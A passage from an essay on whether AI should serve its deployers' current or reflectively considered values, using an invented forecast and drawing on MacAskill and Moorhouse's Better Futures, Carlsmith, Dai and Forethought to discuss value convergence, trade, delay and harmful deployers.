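Each expected value is the sum of every outcome's probability multiplied by its value. By considered values, for example, it is 0.56 + 0.024 + 0 + 0.009 = 0.593. The forecaster's predictions are the same in both cases, but the future looks about a third better by current values than by considered ones.

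The choice between current and considered values also changes which work seems worth doing. In this forecast, AI systems do what their deployers currently want in 80% of futures, and in 70% of those the deployers would still want it after reflection. If better advice raised that 70% to 80%, 0.08 of probability would move from "obeyed but regretted" to "both served". Each of those futures would be worth 0.9 more by considered values, raising expected value by 0.072. The gain by current values would be zero, since the deployers get what they currently want in either case.

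Compare a technical advance that makes AI systems do what deployers currently want in 90% of futures instead of 80%, with all the improvement coming from "neither served":

| Improvement | Gain by considered values | Gain by current values |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed wishes survive reflection 80% of the time, up from 70% | 0.072 | 0 |
| AI systems obey in 90% of futures, up from 80% | 0.073 | 0.100 |

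A funder who uses considered values should be almost indifferent between the two if they cost the same, while one who uses current values should fund only obedience.

The zero is too low for most real deployers, because people usually already want to avoid making a terrible mistake. If the deployers would value a future at 0.7 today solely because they would come to regret it, the better advice also gains 0.024 by their current values. Deployers who care about being right therefore have a reason to devote resources to reflection before they have done any.

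### How much value unreflective wishes would lose

The gain of 0.072 depends heavily on the assumption that a regretted future is worth 0.1. If it were worth 0.8, the same advice would gain 0.016. The loss of value in a regretted future would also be hard to call drastic, so "obeyed but regretted" would no longer count toward the answer to Bensinger's question, which would be 0.19 on either reading. Much of the disagreement about priorities is therefore about how good a future could be if powerful people got what they wanted without much reflection.

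In *Better Futures*, a series of essays published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2025, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even if humanity survives, the future will probably fall far short of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. The opening essay, by MacAskill, divides the problem in two. "Surviving" is the probability that humanity gets through this century without extinction, permanent disempowerment or anything else that would make the future roughly worthless. "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if humanity survives in this sense, as a share of the feasible best. MacAskill illustrates the argument with 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing, which are close to his own views.

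With those numbers, removing every risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible value, a gain of 2%. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 percentage points of value in the 80% of cases where we survive, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

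The same division applies to the invented forecast if "neither served" counts as failing to survive. Surviving is then 0.81, and Flourishing is the expected value divided by 0.81.

| | By considered values | By current values |
|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Gain from removing all risk of "neither served" | 0.139 | 0.188 |
| Gain from making every surviving future worth 1 | 0.217 | 0.008 |

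Improving the futures in which humanity survives offers about one and a half times as much value as ensuring survival when judged by the values deployers would hold after reflection, but less than a twentieth as much when judged by their current values. MacAskill's argument for improving those futures is therefore weak for someone who judges the future by what deployers want today. He regards the difficulty of making progress on this as the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that it deserves priority roughly comparable to survival.

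His low figure for Flourishing rests on an argument that the target is narrow. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Most people would probably call this nearly as good as things can get.

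They then list flaws that its inhabitants might never notice. It may be tiny compared with what was possible. It may treat digital minds as property, or give them so many votes that human values disappear. Its people may have all their preferences satisfied but few of the experiences that matter, or the reverse. One flaw is close to "obeyed but regretted". The first generation with enough power might lock in its unreflective values, although deep reflection would have led it to very different ones. That generation would presumably also settle many of the other questions by its existing opinions.

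A single flaw can remove most of a future's value if that value is the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74, but its value is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. In the toy model that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, the factors are independent and every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only about one in a thousand is worth more than 0.48.

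The model illustrates the claim more than it supports it, since nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they multiply. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth around 10²⁰ times less than a near-best one, which would make work on Flourishing astronomically more important than work on survival. Because this result is so sensitive to an unknown number, it should not carry much weight by itself.

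Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more generally that most moral theories make it hard to achieve most of the value possible. On some theories, value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. Civilisation could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society filling only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. On other theories value has a ceiling, and a modest utopia might come close to it. But they think most of these theories are also demanding. For example, if goods and bads count separately, a civilisation spread across the universe would need to be almost entirely free of bad lives, because even a tiny proportion would add up to an enormous number.

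In one illustration, they give common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a theory with no ceiling and 0.8 on two theories that have one. Someone who found all three equally plausible might take the average, about 0.53. They warn that this average is arbitrary, because it assumes that the three theories agree on how much better the best feasible future is than extinction. The same problem arises for anyone who is unsure whether to use current or considered values and averages 0.593 and 0.802.

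The narrow target has an implication that many people will find hard to accept. On this scale, a future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If common-sense utopia is worth much less than that, people should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious. One could reasonably take the implication as evidence against the theories that produce it. Few deployers would accept such a gamble today, and it is unclear how many would after reflection.

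The fractions can also mislead. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* cautions that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren or hollow. Today's world without any harm or pain might be worth no more than that. A future that is "drastically less than it could have been" can therefore still be one in which almost anyone alive now would be delighted to live.

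Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. If "current values" meant whatever people value once they live in a future, any future could be made to count as excellent this way. Current values are therefore a useful standard only if they are the values the deployers have when they put the AI to work.

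### Whether human values would converge

If everyone would reach the same values after reflection, the deployers' considered values would be the same as humanity's, and it would matter much less who the deployers were. A dictator who reflected well and acted on the resulting values would do about as much good as a parliament.

Carlsmith questions this hope in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worth almost nothing. For example, people who didn't dislike boredom might spend eternity replaying one perfect experience. The worry is usually about AI, and the stock example is the "paperclipper", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. But some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy to replay one perfect experience forever. If they would still be happy with it after reflection,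 then by Yudkowsky's standard they are paperclippers too.

The problem could affect even people who seem to agree. Two utilitarians might both want to fill the universe with pleasure but have slightly different ideas of what perfect pleasure is. They would support the same charities in ordinary life, but with unlimited power, each might build something the other considered nearly worthless. Many people also care most about themselves, their families and their communities. Even if they agree on that principle, they disagree on what to do because each wants different people to benefit.

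Carlsmith calls the idea that human values will robustly converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". He still thinks plenty of humans would produce a future far better than paperclips, and he doesn't conclude that people are paperclippers to each other. He questions several steps in the argument for that conclusion, including the claim that small differences in values become disastrous given enough power. Much of the alarm comes from imagining one agent who takes over the universe and pushes everything towards a single goal.

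*I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a page of replies to his essay, includes a dispute about how far the worry extends. One participant argued that if people with different values were a threat simply by existing, ordinary population growth would be bad for everybody already alive, which seems wrong. Another answered that in normal life people's concerns overlap, most people care about each other, and hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. But Bob might be horrified by Alice becoming dictator of the universe, this participant added, even if her everyday choices do him no harm. The reply seems right to me only in cases such as trade and law, where others can object. Deployers of a dominant AI could be much closer to Alice's position as dictator.

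Agreement in ordinary life is also weak evidence that people would agree after reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that people with very different outlooks all want health, wealth and freedom, largely because these help with almost any goal. Once people have plenty of them, they will have to decide what to use them for, and they may disagree. People also have reasons to conform while they depend on each other for trade and safety. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have reflected very little so far, so small differences between their views could become large as they reflect more.

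There are reasons for optimism. Much moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts, or from errors in reasoning that people would admit if shown them. Advanced AI could correct both, and could let each person simulate millions of years of reflection from many starting points. Forethought accepts that this would help but doubts it would be enough, whether or not moral realism is true. If there is a correct moral view, it may strike most people as alien, and they may avoid learning it or learn it without changing what they do. If there isn't, there is no single view for people to converge on, and too much is left open about where they start and how they reflect. Even one person could reach different views depending on the path their reflection took.

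Wealth might make people more generous, because most people want only so much for themselves. The evidence so far is thin. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. Very rich people may also have unlimited desires for things that benefit nobody else, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

Convergence also requires people to care about what is right. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai thinks the vast majority play status games instead of trying to work this out by careful philosophical reasoning. Moral philosophers and alignment researchers may overlook this because they are unusually interested in correcting their own moral beliefs. If Dai is right, an idealisation procedure that turns everyone into a patient philosopher gives most of them a motive they lack. A procedure that changed them less would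 preserve their desire for status within their own group, and groups that admire different things might then move further apart.

### Trade and delay

People who never come to agree might still each get most of what they want by trading. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets the other galaxies, each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own values. Forethought considers such trade the most likely route to a very good future. Groups could also create things they both value. For example, if one group values bliss and the other values wisdom, they could create a society whose members have enough of both to satisfy each group.

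The gains from trade are much smaller if each group wants as much as possible of a different thing. They can be small even between groups that look similar. For example, two religions that both value worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Trade also requires both sides to have something to offer. If the deployers of the most powerful AI control nearly everything, they have little need to bargain with anyone, and they may devote nothing to a view that none of them holds.

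MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, given survival, at below 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. This range isn't directly comparable to the 73% in the invented forecast, because his estimate refers to the best feasible future by the correct moral view, while the forecast refers to the deployers' considered values.

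Another hope is that deployers will choose to reflect before they do anything irreversible. MacAskill uses "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a near-best future without yet knowing what that future is. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would be very low, many moral outlooks could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully while many options remained open. Dai likewise gives priority to preserving "normative option value", meaning the ability to do the best thing eventually, with the most resources.

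Waiting can do harm, however, and whether it is worthwhile may depend on the yardstick. Suppose a ten-year pause would cut the share of obeyed wishes that deployers later regret from 30% to 15%. Suppose it would also give less careful rivals time to catch up, raising the chance of "neither served" from 0.19 to 0.24 and lowering the chance of obedience from 0.80 to 0.75. The expected value would rise from 0.593 to 0.658 by considered values but fall from 0.802 to 0.752 by current values. Deployers who care only about getting what they want today would refuse the pause, even though they would be grateful for it after reflection.

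Many deployers may accept only a limited kind of reflection. Forethought compares them to politicians, who tend to choose advisers with a similar outlook and ask them how to carry out their programme, rather than whether it is a mistake. An AI could give a government excellent advice of this kind for decades without leading it to question its aims.

### Deployers whose aims harm everyone else

An AI can do what its deployers intended on both readings and still make the future worse for everyone else. The mayor who would rig the election even after a year's thought is a small example. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus worries about a much larger one under the heading "human misalignment". He writes that most fanatical ideologies demonise outsiders, and that their followers may believe it is good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who may include nearly everyone outside the movement.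 With advanced technology, people with such a wish could carry it out on a larger scale than that of the concentration camps or the Gulag.

Reflection might remove some wishes to harm people. A persecutor who believes false things about his victims could stop hating them once he learned the truth. But someone who wants to punish people as an end in itself, and approves of having that wish, might keep it through any procedure that starts from his values. He might also refuse any reflection that could change his mind.

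In the invented forecast, suppose that 0.10 of the 0.56 for "both served" consists of futures like this, and that humanity's considered values match the deployers' except that they give these futures a value of −0.5, on a scale where 0 is as bad as extinction. The expected value is still 0.593 by the deployers' values, but 0.443 by humanity's. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises the product-of-factors model for leaving out negative values, since multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 can never give a negative result. It argues that this omission is a major mistake because futures of negative value are easy to imagine.

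Negative values can turn an improvement in AI obedience into a loss. By the considered values in the example, a future in which AI obeys ordinary deployers is worth 0.73 on average. Making AI more obedient therefore does good overall only if few enough of the newly obedient systems serve harmful deployers:

| Value of a future that serves harmful deployers | Share of harmful deployers at which more obedience does no good |
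|---|---|
| −0.5 | 59% |
| −10 | 6.8% |
| −10,000 | 0.007% |

The last value has some basis. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration of three moral theories, the worst feasible future has a value of −10,000 on one theory and −1 on the other two. Someone who takes the theory with the −10,000 value seriously should worry about who controls AI even if nearly all potential deployers are decent.

Harmful deployers can also undermine trade by making threats. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob is worse off whether he gives in or refuses. Forethought thinks that using even a small share of resources to carry out such threats could destroy most of the future's value if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, which would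 put them at a disadvantage.

One response is to prevent any single group from deciding everything according to its own values. Carlsmith suggests treating alignment partly as a balance-of-power problem, since people have always lived alongside others whom they wouldn't trust with absolute control. He adds that good values still need enough power behind them to be protected. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, propose a parliamentary approach to alignment, drawing on the idea of a moral parliament, in which several moral views are represented and none has sole control. An AI built this way might refuse the mayor's request because it would be wrong according to most of the views represented. The AI would then fail to do what its deployer intended on either reading, but the future would be better by most people's values.
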